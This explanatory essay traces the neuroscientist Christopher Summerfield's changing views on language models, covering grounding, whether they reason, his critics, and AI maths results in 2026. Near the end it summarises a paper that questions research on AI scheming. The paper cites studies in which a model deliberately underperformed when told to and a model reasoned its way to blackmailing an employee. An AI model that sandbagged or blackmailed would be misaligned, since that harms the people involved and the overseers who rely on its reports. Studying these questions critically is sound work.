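# Christopher Summerfield's changing view of language models, from "Natural General Intelligence" to "These Strange New Minds"

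## What Summerfield argued in "Natural General Intelligence" (2022)

Christopher Summerfield is a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Oxford, where he runs a laboratory that studies how people make decisions. He has also worked in AI research for years. According to Penguin Random House's author biography, *Christopher Summerfield*, he is a professor at Oxford and a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind. He has since become a research director at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. His academic book *Natural General Intelligence* (2022) compares AI systems with brains, and *These Strange New Minds* (2025) explains language models to general readers. Between the two books, he changed his mind about some of what language models can do.

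A large language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Scale means the size of the model and the amount of data and computation used to train it. *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, a survey of the field from the same period, attributes the recent breakthroughs to simple network computations repeated at very large scale. Much of the argument about these models concerns grounding, the connection of words to what they stand for through perception and action. A language model has only sentences containing the word "wet", without the experience of touching water from which a child learns it.

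The term "inductive bias" also matters for the 2022 book. It means an assumption built into a learning system that makes it favour some solutions over others. For example, convolutional image-recognition networks apply the same small filter at every position in a picture. This design builds in the assumption that a cat in the left corner is the same kind of thing as a cat in the right corner, so the network doesn't have to learn this separately for each place.

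Before the book, Summerfield had argued that a better understanding of biological brains would help people build intelligent machines. He made this argument in "Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence", a 2017 review in the journal *Neuron* written with Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, and two other DeepMind neuroscientists, Dharshan Kumaran and Matthew Botvinick. The review is on the reading list of his Oxford course, *How to Build a Brain from Scratch*, whose lectures pair algorithms with brain systems, such as convolutional networks with the part of the visual cortex that recognises objects. He told his college that the book was "meant to accompany" that course (Wadham College, *How understanding the brain can help us build AI*, 2023).

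### Writing and publication

Summerfield wrote *Natural General Intelligence* in ten months. Two large language models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher, appeared before he had finished. The book was due to go into production in about July 2022, three or four months after he submitted it, so he must have submitted it in about March or April. The fullest account of how the book came about and what he meant by it is his conversation with Paul Middlebrooks on the Brain Inspired podcast, *BI 159 Chris Summerfield*, released on 26 January 2023.

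By July, a couple of language models had become what Summerfield called an explosion of models and start-ups. When the publisher asked whether he wanted to update anything, he said he would need to rewrite the whole book. He did replace the pictures that AI had generated from text, because the early examples now looked "a bit rubbish". He told Middlebrooks that the AI side of the book was out of date three months after he submitted it. He did not say the same of the neuroscience, and he thought many of the AI ideas would still be new to neuroscientists.

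Oxford University Press published Summerfield's *Natural General Intelligence* (2022) in Britain on 15 December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but he had finished the book well before that release. Library catalogues list it as Summerfield (2023), after its imprint year.

### What AI shares with the brain

Summerfield told Middlebrooks that he wanted to present both sides of the old debates and show where each was missing the other's point, not to champion one view. He did, however, think that some newcomers to machine learning get the history wrong when they say it is unclear what the field has ever learned from the brain. Psychology and AI have developed together since the first symbolic programs, and the people who built the first successful neural networks either had trained in psychology or neuroscience or named those fields as their inspiration.

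His more recent examples are memory gating and meta-learning. Gating is the central device of the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a design for handling sequences that was standard before today's language models. The network carries a memory $c$ from step to step and updates it by a rule of the form

$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$

where $g_t$ is new information and $f_t$ and $i_t$ are "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step. When $f_t$ is near 1 and $i_t$ near 0, the old content survives untouched. A third gate controls how much of the memory reaches the output, so the network can hold something in a pending state and release it when it becomes useful. Neuroscientists have a similar account of working memory, in which the prefrontal cortex holds information and the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain, control when it changes.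 The book tells the story of this parallel, and Middlebrooks said he had not fully appreciated it before.

A parallel is weaker evidence than an influence, though, and Summerfield said he was not sure that Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the LSTM's inventors, would call neuroscience an inspiration. Meta-learning, which trains a system across many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly, is stronger evidence. Summerfield traced one powerful version directly to ideas about the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia, in a paper whose first and senior authors were both neuroscientists. The historical claim therefore holds, at least for neural networks in general and for this kind of meta-learning. But the next advance doesn't have to come from neuroscience, and he readily granted that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, did not.

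### Inductive bias and the choice of problem

The later chapters discuss a long dispute over how much structure engineers should build into a learning system. Some cognitive scientists argue that neural networks are too uniform to reason as people do and need explicit mechanisms for handling discrete symbols and rules. Many machine-learning researchers reply that their systems work, unlike those of their critics.

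Summerfield found fault with both. He said the critics seldom ask whether the structure they want might emerge during training. Neural networks can learn several kinds of rule-based inference given suitable constraints, and believers in rules could take that as vindication, but the critics look for corner cases where the networks fail. He said the engineers dismiss cognitive science even though their own work is what it recommends. He borrowed a point from Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, that a machine-learning researcher's job is to find good inductive biases.

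Summerfield argued that successful biases tend to mirror properties of the natural world. Time runs forward, so memory is useful. Recent events usually matter more than distant ones, but relevance does not decline linearly, and some facts are irrelevant for a long time before they suddenly matter. A system therefore benefits from more than one kind of memory. Psychologists find several kinds in people, and the LSTM has a version of the same division. This explanation is attractive, but it was made after the designs had already succeeded. Almost any design that works can be matched to some feature of the world, so a harder test would be to pick the feature first and predict which design will work best.

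Summerfield told Middlebrooks that he had really tried to make the point in the book that "there is no right way to build AI", only solutions to particular problems. In his view, a system that will only ever do one thing should be tailored to it, while one that must cope with great variety needs fewer built-in assumptions. He thought that people who seem to disagree about method are very often disagreeing about what they want to build.

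Early AI researchers could ignore this because they chose tasks such as chess and theorem-proving, which have little to do with everyday life. Summerfield thought the goal became odd once researchers wanted to build a system that behaves like a person in the natural world. There are already eight billion people, and we can make more without AI. People are also unlikely to give a machine a human body and a human social life. He compared the usual judgments of AI to a mistake described by the primatologist Frans de Waal, that of judging animals by human standards when they are clever in other ways. The same worry made Summerfield reluctant to use the word "intelligence" in the book's title. He disliked the word because of the history of intelligence testing, including its early links with eugenics, and kept it only because he could not think of another.

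### Why he doubted that reward is enough

In "Reward is enough", David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed something close to a single problem that contains all the others. According to the summary in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), they suggested that maximising total reward may be enough to account for intelligence and the abilities that go with it. Their background is reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Formally, the system maximises the expected value of a sum such as $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

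Summerfield distinguished two readings of the hypothesis. On one, anything can be called reward, including curiosity and accurate prediction, so no evidence could count against the idea. He took the intended claim to be bolder, that the reward function is simple enough for a researcher to write down. He called this claim defensible and its proponents very accomplished, but he did not believe it.

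Part of his reason was that games are a poor guide to life. In Go or an Atari game, the score comes from outside the player. Nature has no such score. The reward of an apple is its taste or the easing of hunger, sensations that the animal's own brain produces and values. "There are no rewards, there's just observations", as he put it. An animal must therefore generate its rewards internally, and something has to stop it from cheating, because a creature free to decide what is good could decide that lying on the sofa is good and starve. Evolution has somehow shaped human rewards so that this seldom happens, but nobody can specify how. The alternative is to assign points to everything in the world by hand, as a games designer would, with perhaps ten for a sunset and thirty for a football match, which would take more time than anyone has.

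He also doubted that living creatures optimise as the theory requires. A learning algorithm converges on good behaviour by sampling its world many times, but a person lives only once and sees a tiny part of what could happen. Summerfield said that when he arrives in a strange city, he gets by on blunt assumptions, misunderstands a good deal and forgets most of it when he goes home.

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that evolution had a very simple criterion, the survival of offspring, and still produced intelligence. Summerfield partly conceded this, saying that optimisation might describe evolution even if it does not describe a single lifetime. But the concession does little to weaken his argument, since an engineer who relied on it would need something like the time evolution took, or a good substitute for it.

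Summerfield was interested in other people as the substitute. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned from records of human games, but a later version did better by playing only against itself, which encouraged the view that human data was unnecessary. He said language models had pushed thinking back towards human data. By January 2023 developers were taking up reinforcement learning from human feedback, further training in which a model is rewarded for answers that people prefer. Such a model still maximises a reward, so the method does not refute Silver and his colleagues outright. But its reward function has to be learned from a great many human judgments rather than written as a short formula, much as Summerfield's objection would lead one to expect.

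He said he had covered this very little in the book, although his own group at DeepMind worked on it. In November 2022, a month before the book came out, Michiel Bakker, Summerfield and colleagues released *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They trained a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in the network) to write statements that a divided group could accept. Participants wrote their opinions on thousands of moral and political questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich, and then rated the model's statements. They preferred these to statements from ordinary prompted language models more than 70 per cent of the time. When the researchers left some members' opinions out of the model's input without telling them, those members were more likely to disagree with the resulting statement, which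 suggests that the model was drawing on what each person had written rather than producing agreeable generalities.

Summerfield was working with language models before ChatGPT was released. While his book was in production, he and his colleagues were training one to deal with the reasons people give for their views on contested questions.

### Language models and the senses

Language models have a modest place in the book. None of its eight chapter titles names language models or scale, though "The language of thought" (chapter 3) and "The structure of knowledge" (chapter 4) touch on the subject. Middlebrooks found that Summerfield alluded to the models often, but he recalled only one line about how they compare with human psychology and the brain, in which Summerfield wrote, in effect, that this was not yet clear.

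Others were more certain than Summerfield at the time. Some held that a system trained only on text could not understand anything, however fluent it became, because it had no experience of the world. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argued instead, in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, that such models probably do capture important aspects of meaning. They reasoned that a concept gets much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. Felix Hill worked at DeepMind, as Summerfield did, so Summerfield had ready access to the optimistic case.

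After *Natural General Intelligence* was published, Summerfield said that he had been wrong about grounding, the idea that a model must see or touch the world before it can understand language. The evidence that he believed this in 2022 is his own later recollection. Neither the publisher's description of the book nor the January 2023 interview attributes the claim to the book.

In January 2023 he made a similar but weaker claim, telling Middlebrooks that human intelligence depends on bodily movement and on dealings with other people. Recognising an object, he said, partly means knowing how to pick it up. He suggested that people acquire even an abstraction as simple as "three" by moving their hands or eyes to three different places. He inferred that a machine without a body or a social life would have a different intelligence from ours, but not that it would have none. In the same conversation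 he guessed that ChatGPT, despite its mistakes, would answer general-knowledge questions better than any living person.

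## His reversal on whether language models need the senses

Summerfield gave his plainest account of the change on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in June 2025. He had once thought that nobody could know what a cat is just by reading about cats, and that a system would have to see one. "It turned out I was wrong", he said, according to the transcript in Metacast's *How AI Learned to Talk and What It Means* (2025), adding that so were a great many other people. He called the discovery that a system can learn about reality from words alone "perhaps the most astonishing scientific discovery of the 21st century".

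The belief had been common. In April 2020, a month before OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, *Experience Grounds Language* stated that "language learning needs perception". The paper cited evidence that children need to perceive the world, as well as hear speech, to learn a language. It also argued that sight provides a great deal of experience that no text could record. These were reasonable grounds at the time, because the only known learners of language were people, who have senses.

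### When he changed his mind

Summerfield did not say when he changed his mind, but his account offers clues. By 2015, he recalled, a network could train on the complete works of Shakespeare and produce text that looked a lot like Shakespeare but made no sense. He thought then that powerful networks and large amounts of data would never solve the problem by themselves. He also said that in 2018 nobody knew how to build a system that could solve simultaneous equations posed in ordinary language. He said the discovery that training a large network could produce such abilities came in the years since 2019.

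His disbelief therefore dates from roughly 2015 to 2018. GPT-3 was out before he began *Natural General Intelligence*, and Gopher followed while he was writing it, so he may have given up part of his disbelief before he finished that book. In January 2023 he told Brain Inspired that generative models had gone through a step change since 2019. He had fully changed his mind by the end of 2023, when he finished *These Strange New Minds*, which argues for the new view. That book came out only in 2025, so the publication dates make the reversal look later and more sudden than it probably was. This timeline depends on his memory of what he had thought seven to ten years earlier.

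### How much he claims

Summerfield said on the podcast that "almost everything" can be learned from words alone, enough to hold a conversation that any educated person would call intelligent. The episode's description dropped the qualification, saying "you can learn everything from words alone". A system could hold such a conversation and still fail to find the cat in a photograph. In the same month, he said in Nautilus' *AI Has Already Run Us Over the Cliff* (2025) that skill at formal problems, such as Go, does not necessarily equip a system for the real world, where things are messy and challenges arise without warning.

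Summerfield makes a similar qualification in the book, in a passage that Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, quotes in her review for the TLS (2025). He writes that people can acquire meaning by two routes: a "high road" of linguistic data, on which they learn that "spider" goes with "web", and a "low road" of perceptual data, on which they see the spider. Most people use both, but a model that learns only from text has only the high road. Although he no longer treats the senses as necessary for knowing about the world, he concludes that any thinking such a model does will inevitably be very different from ours.

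He returned to the subject in April 2026, on *Episode 637* of the unSILOed Podcast. He said he had been surprised that language "contains enough structure" to reveal patterns one would expect to learn only by seeing. He compared a language model to someone who relies on hearsay. People use hearsay too, but they can check it against their senses, while a model can only compare one report with another. Even so, he thought a model's inferences about the world were surprisingly accurate, provided it had a huge volume of text and processed it well.

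### How word counts can carry meaning

The theory behind this claim is distributional semantics, which holds that a word's meaning can be recovered from the words it occurs with. According to Mitchell's review, the book presents the abilities of language models as strong evidence for the theory. As an invented example, suppose that someone counts how often each of three words appears near "fur", "feed" and "engine" in a collection of sentences.

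| | fur | feed | engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| dog | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Each row is a list of numbers, or vector, and one can picture it as an arrow pointing in some direction. The usual measure of likeness is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

$\cos(u,v) = \dfrac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$

The top of the fraction multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of the arrows, so that a common word does not look different from a rare one just because its counts are larger. With counts like these, a value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means nothing in common. For cat and dog the top is $8 \times 7 + 6 \times 7 + 0 \times 0 = 98$, the lengths are 10 and about 9.9, and the cosine is about 0.99. For cat and car the top is only 6, and the cosine is about 0.07. Cat is therefore much closer to dog than to car, even though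 nobody labelled cats and dogs as animals.

Real text contains more kinds of evidence than this. Connell and Lynott (2024) describe three in *What Can Language Models Tell Us About Human Cognition?* Words can go together within a sentence, as "brown" does with "eyes". They can fill the same place in different sentences, as "brown" and "blue" do before "eyes". Or they can belong to the same story without any grammatical link, as "apple" and "gravity" do in the tale of Newton.

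A language model learns its vectors by trying to predict the next word, not by keeping a table of counts, and adjusts them when its predictions are poor. After "she took her sick", "cat" and "dog" are both likely and "car" is not, so training makes the vectors for "cat" and "dog" more similar. The model also adjusts a word's vector to fit the words around it. Mitchell's example is "bill", which means one thing near "bird" and "beak" and another near "plumber" and "cost".

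### The grounding objection

The table relates words only to other words, so nothing in it links "cat" to an actual cat. If someone replaced each word throughout the collection with its own nonsense syllable, the counts would not change and the first cosine would still be 0.99. A reader who had only the syllables would know that two of them were alike, but not that they stood for animals.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review of the debate, traces this difficulty to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who compared such a system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more Chinese. Harnad concluded that some symbols must get their meaning from the senses, and Emily Bender and Alexander Koller later restated the problem for language models. Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy similarly argued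 that models built on word patterns miss the perceptual content, goals and beliefs that words carry for people, even though the models come close to human judgments of which words are similar.

One answer is that a real language has far more than three columns. Piantadosi and Hill's argument from the relations between concepts is more plausible when there are millions of them, because millions of relations constrain what a word could mean much more tightly than three do. They still don't attach the word to an object.

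In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguished several things that people call grounding. They argued that only one matters to the objection, namely whether a model's internal states refer to things in the world. Using philosophical theories of representation, they argued that a language model can meet this condition without a body. They did not think that reference amounts to understanding, and warned that the debate sometimes confuses the two.

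The psychologist Gary Lupyan made another argument against the objection in Brain Inspired's *BI 164 Gary Lupyan*. If a system with no grounding has no meaning at all, he asked, how much grounding would it need? It would be odd if a little sensory data suddenly made every word meaningful. This is a good argument against an all-or-nothing view of meaning, but a weaker one against the view that meaning comes in degrees. On that view, a text-only model might know a great deal about contracts and less about smells.

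Much of the remaining disagreement is about what each side wants grounding to explain. A model's good answers don't settle what makes the word "cat" refer to cats. But Summerfield's claim is about what a system can learn and talk about sensibly, which can be tested.

### What text can teach

Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, explain why text might teach so much. A vocabulary contains abstractions that earlier generations worked out. Few people could invent number words, but children learn them readily. People who lack them struggle to represent exact quantities, even when they live in a society that uses numbers. In this account, words play a much larger role than they did in Summerfield's view in January 2023, when he traced the idea of "three" to bodily movement.

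Lupyan et al. argue that a network that has to predict such a language well ends up learning about what produced it, the world as people see it. They describe the result as a compressed model of the world that includes causal links and relations between perceptions. For instance, a sentence about someone dropping a glass on a stone floor is often followed by one about broken glass. A network that predicts the second sentence has learned something about what glass does, whether or not it has anything else we would call knowledge of glass.

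This is close to Summerfield's position and helps to explain his surprise, but the explanation came after the success it explains. Lupyan et al. say that the most direct test would compare networks that learn from language with those that learn only from other data. They predict that the networks without language would struggle with analogies and with working out what others believe. If they are right, the result would show that language is important for these abilities, but not that the senses are unnecessary. Showing that would require comparing models with and without sensory data.

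*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) made one such comparison, between models trained on both pictures and text and corresponding models trained on text alone. On a task about sensory contrasts, every model scored between 50 and 70 per cent, and the models trained with pictures did no better than their text-only counterparts and sometimes did worse. This gives some support to Summerfield's later view. But all the scores were low, and most models represented visual words less well than words for the other senses. The models had learned only part of what people know from seeing through text, and adding pictures did not teach them the rest.

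*Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) reviews other results, which are mixed. Text-only models can use spatial terms such as "left" and "right" to reason about finding a route, although they have never moved anywhere. But when researchers asked such models to rate the properties of words, their ratings matched people's less well on sensory and motor properties than on others. This is roughly what one would expect from Summerfield's two roads.

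In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers suggested why adding senses might make so little difference to a model's answers. He used a well-known thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has always lived in a room without any. An ideal Mary could answer many questions about red before she saw it. Seeing it gives her a new experience and perhaps a new concept, but it need not make her better at answering questions. Chalmers also pointed out that text contains a great deal about what people have seen, heard and touched, so a text-only model has a kind of indirect grounding. That qualifies Summerfield's remark that a model learns "without ever having any sensory knowledge of the world".

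### What language leaves out

Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, thinks that language is not enough. In his *Daedalus* essay *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) argues that intelligence starts with a capacity to model a changing world and predict the effects of one's actions. Young children and mice have this capacity without language, and in his view brains have it from the start. His argument has little to do with language models' lack of senses.

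His main example is a test of physical common sense. Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues showed models pictures of stacked blocks and asked whether the stacks were stable. The models could name the colours of the blocks but struggled to match people's judgments of stability. An older program did much better. It reconstructed the scene in three dimensions and ran it forward for a few moments in a rough physics simulation, like those in video games.

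The models that failed could all take in images, so their failure is poor evidence that language models fail because they cannot see. The evidence also dates from January 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. A follow-up by Tenenbaum and his colleagues is more relevant to Summerfield's claim. They described the scenes in words instead of pictures, for example as tall stacks of red blocks near the middle of a table and short stacks at the edge. A language model translated each description into code for a simulation. The simulations predicted people's guesses about which colour would fall off if someone bumped the table, almost as well as the version with pictures had. The descriptions contained enough information to reason about the scene. But the reasoning depended on a simulator that human scientists had at least partly written, whereas Summerfield thinks a model can learn what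 it needs from text.

Language models still make mistakes when they interpret images. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. Across all 18 models, 73 per cent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, most commonly misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and miscounting objects.

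That figure needs careful interpretation because images accompanied 58 per cent of the questions. Visual errors would have been common even if the pictures were no harder than the text. An AI judge also sorted the errors by cause, though a second judge from another company put the figure at 72 per cent. Even so, the models did have more difficulty with pictures. Kelly and colleagues arranged the questions in sets of four close variants and checked whether a model answered all four correctly on four tries each. The nine leading models did so for 83 to 97 per cent of the text-only sets, but for only 64 to 89 per cent of those with images. More reasoning did little to help with the visual questions. When the researchers cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score on this measure fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by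 only 3 on visual ones.

None of this contradicts Summerfield, who never said that reading teaches a system to see. The result supports the limit he set, because a system can talk very well about the world and still misread a simple picture of it. A model that miscounts the mugs, for example, may still be able to explain why hot coffee steams.

The exam can't show how much a model could have learned without pictures, because the models that took it can all process images. Current models generally learn from images as well as text, as Summerfield acknowledged in April 2026 when he corrected himself after saying that models "just have language". If one of them describes a cat well, nobody can tell from the answer whether it learned about cats from sentences or photographs. A clean test would need two models of the same size and design, trained on the same text, with images added for only one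 of them. Older systems provide better evidence for his claim, because GPT-3 and the first version of ChatGPT learned from text alone and could already talk sensibly about cats.

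## His 2025 case that language models reason

Summerfield's second book, *These Strange New Minds* (2025), centres on whether a system that talks sensibly is thinking. The third of its six parts spends eight chapters on the question, under the heading "Do language models think?". Summerfield had heard people argue about it at academic conferences and in the pub. He said in the June 2025 interview transcribed by Metacast that he felt most of them lacked a clear, computational idea of what thinking is. He thought a cognitive scientist who had worked in AI could supply one.

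Summerfield finished the main text of *These Strange New Minds* at the end of 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT, so its main examples are models such as GPT-4. Viking published the book in March 2025, on the 11th in the United States according to Kirkus Reviews, and those models were already old by the time most people read it.

A later afterword reports that models had become better at reasoning and conversation in two years, had begun to carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and had become more useful to criminals, according to Reason's April 2026 review, *A Cognitive Neuroscientist's Take on How AI Models Think*. A more guarded passage, which a reader copied onto the Goodreads page for *These Strange New Minds*, seems to come from the same afterword. In it, Summerfield wrote that for ten months people had suspected AI of "hitting a wall". He judged models better than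 the average person at pub quizzes and programming, but still worse than quiz enthusiasts and software engineers. He was waiting for a "Eureka moment", a result too novel to be a clever reassembly of the training data.

### From information processing to reasoning

Summerfield describes his view as broadly functionalist. Functionalism holds that a mental term such as "reasoning" applies to a system because of what it does, regardless of what it is made of. A person who reasons takes in some facts, works through intermediate steps and reaches a conclusion that the facts support. A cognitive scientist can describe this as information processing, without mentioning neurons. Summerfield grants that language models "work by multiplying together large matrices of numbers" while brains use electrical signals in living tissue, but he doesn't think this difference settles whether a model can think.

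Early in the book, Summerfield gives GPT-4 two questions that Alan Turing proposed in 1950 for telling a machine from a person. It added 34,957 and 70,764 correctly and found the winning rook move in a simple chess ending. This is fairly weak evidence of reasoning, because Turing's paper is famous and includes the answer to the chess problem. But the paper gives the wrong answer to the sum, 105,621, and GPT-4 gave the correct one, 105,721. By June 2025 Summerfield was making the stronger claim that models reasoned better than most educated people on formal problems such as maths and logic.

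Summerfield concludes that if a system reasons like a human, "we may as well use the term reasoning". In the book he applies a "duck test", by which we should assume that something that swims and quacks like a duck probably is one. He writes that anyone who denies that models think at all needs "a new and rather convoluted definition" of thinking. According to Publishers Weekly's summary (*These Strange New Minds*, 2024), he answers the objection that a model only predicts the next word by arguing that people also learn by making predictions and correcting their mistakes.

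The duck test is based only on behaviour, whereas functionalists usually also care about what happens inside a system and how one state leads to the next. A student who had memorised the answers to a logic exam would pass it without reasoning, so good scores are evidence of reasoning only when memory can't explain them. Summerfield does have some evidence about the process. He told Nautilus that models work through steps in ordinary language, much as a person might, and that spelling out the steps makes them more likely to find a good solution. It is hard to see why that would help a model that was only looking up the answer.

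### Exceptionalists and equivalentists

Summerfield sorts the two sides of the debate into exceptionalists, who reserve mental terms for humans, and equivalentists, who apply them to an AI system that performs as a human does. He told the interviewer that the distinction was a "cartoon" of two extremes and that most views lie between them. His own view is much closer to the equivalentist end. He called exceptionalism defensible but ideological, because an exceptionalist would refuse to say that a machine was reasoning, however well it performed. He sympathised with the wish to protect what is special about people. But in the book he compares exceptionalists, "somewhat cheekily" as he put it, to people who rejected Darwin or the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun.

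In Summerfield's view, the ability to reason doesn't make a model the moral equal of a person, give it human motives, or make our relationships with it like those we have with one another. He told Nautilus that it was more useful to think of AI as a tool, a service provided by a technology company, even if people were tempted to treat it as human. In the book he considers it unlikely that language models will ever be sentient, since they have no physical sensations, but in the Nautilus interview he said that nobody would ever know for sure.

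In the book's introduction, Summerfield writes that models can reason "in ways that resemble human thinking", but also that their cognition is "still fundamentally unlike ours". These statements seem to conflict, but both can be true if models resemble humans in their reasoning steps and results and differ in how they learned and what they lack. On that reading, his claim is more modest than the word "minds" in the title suggests.

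### Whether his estimate rose

In January 2023, Summerfield guessed on the podcast *Brain Inspired* that ChatGPT, though not always right, knew more than anyone alive, but added that he might have to think about it a bit more. In *These Strange New Minds*, he writes that each of the major models knows more about the world than any single human who has ever lived, and calls this "undoubtedly true". His estimate of their knowledge had hardly changed, but he was more confident of it.

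He changed his mind more about what kind of system a language model was. In a January 2023 podcast he listed ChatGPT with a pocket calculator and AlphaGo among machines that beat people in narrow domains. In the book he contrasts language models with narrow systems such as AlphaGo, because language can express almost anything that people know and a model that has language can recombine all of that knowledge. GPT-4 came out in between, so he had a better model to judge. Comparing the two statements may also exaggerate the change, since he was already speculating in the podcast about why transformers were so good at combining ideas.

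His estimate of language models' reasoning rose again after he wrote the afterword, where he ranked them above the average person and below the specialists. By the June 2025 interview, he thought the view that they were not very good at reasoning was hard to defend, and said it had been hard to defend even in 2023.

### The critics

Melanie Mitchell reviewed the book warmly in the TLS but was not convinced by this part of it. She argued that Summerfield conflates the debate about whether any machine could ever think with the debate about whether today's language models do. Someone can believe that a machine could think but that today's language models don't. It is unfair to call such a person an exceptionalist, because they don't believe that humans are special and could change their mind if the evidence changed.

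Mitchell also thought the duck test unreliable because people are poor judges of whether something understands. In the 1960s a chatbot called Eliza imitated a psychotherapist by fitting users' words into stock phrases such as "Tell me more about", and many users believed it understood them deeply. Today's models are far more sophisticated, but if nobody agrees on what real understanding is, it is hard to know when an imitation is fooling us. She pointed out that language models arguably have no sense of self, motivations, feelings or memory of their own experiences. Summerfield himself describes many of these differences from humans, and Mitchell thought his descriptions could be used to argue against his conclusion.

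The alternative she discussed is to treat a language model as a "cultural technology", like a library. The Library of Congress contains more information than any person could learn, but nobody would normally say it knows things. The choice of description also has practical consequences, because a mind that reads a book and thinks about it does not infringe copyright, but a library that hosts illegal copies does.

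Her objections are stronger against the word "mind" than against "reasoning". A system could solve a logic puzzle without feelings or a wish to survive. And a library, unlike a language model, can't work out the answer to a question that none of its books answers. But she is right that Summerfield's label is too broad. He can answer people who doubt the abilities of current models by citing the models' test results, and he doesn't need to suggest that the doubters are defending human uniqueness.

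The Washington Post's review complained more generally that the book "glosses over some of the key arguments from AI critics", according to the longer extract on Book Marks. Penguin Random House's page for *These Strange New Minds* quotes only the review's praise. Summerfield does address the critics, in chapters called "The reductionist critique" and "Duck or parrot?", and Reason's reviewer thought that he took the sceptics seriously. The complaint applies better to Mitchell's distinction between the two debates, which he passes over too quickly.

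### Clever Hans and the mathematics of 2026

Summerfield agrees that people read too much into machines. He gave the interviewer the example of Clever Hans, a performing horse of the early twentieth century that seemed to do sums by stamping out the answers with its hoof, but was watching its trainer, who unconsciously signalled when to stop. Summerfield thinks people make a similar mistake when they take a chatbot for a friend. But he considers the models' ability a separate question, on which "the numbers are the numbers". He added that there were lots of things models couldn't do and that they were "still not fully robust".

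Test scores can mislead if the questions, or very similar ones, were in a model's training data. Unsolved problems are a better test, and AI systems solved several in 2026. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026).

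On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A computer checked the proof, so its correctness doesn't depend on how impressive it sounds to readers.

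Credit for the Navier–Stokes solution is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents had a human hint, but they still had to complete a very difficult proof. The dispute does not affect the Erdős result, which is therefore the better candidate for the Eureka moment that Summerfield was waiting for in the afterword.

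These results are strong evidence for his claim that language models can reason, at least in mathematics, because a model can't solve an open problem by recalling a memorised answer. They don't address Mitchell's points about selves and feelings, and they come from the kind of formal problem he already thought models were best at. He was also right about robustness, since the leading models of 2026 still made mistakes about simple pictures.

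### Reasoning without intentions

A month after the interview, in *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warned against reading intentions into what models do. They criticised research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers don't want. They compared this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted his signs.

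The paper distinguishes capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. Reasoning is a capability, but scheming also requires a propensity, which is much harder to establish. In one study, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. This shows that a model can underperform deliberately, but a model that was only following instructions would do the same. In another, a model worked out that it could blackmail an employee, but the researchers had written a story in which it had no other way to reach its goal. Summerfield and his colleagues compared such a model to an actor playing a gangster, since a convincing performance is little evidence of what the actor wants.

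Saying that a model reasoned its way to blackmail is therefore consistent with saying that nobody has shown that it wanted to. Summerfield and colleagues allow that a functionalist may reasonably use mental terms for AI, but argue that many of the studies don't justify the terms they use. Their criticism applies to the evidence available by mid-2025, and they do not claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models.

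The paper and the book are still in some tension. With the duck test, Summerfield treats thinking as the simple explanation of a model's behaviour and dismisses the alternatives as "abstruse", whereas the paper recommends avoiding mental explanations when simpler ones are available. The paper also notes that researchers disagree about whether the steps a model writes down reflect how it reached its answer, which weakens the evidence that Summerfield gave Nautilus. But the simplest explanation can differ from case to case. Reasoning is a simpler explanation than memory when a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before, but if it lies in a story that researchers wrote to reward lying, the simpler explanation may be that it is playing a role.

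## Scale, the transformer and brain-inspired design

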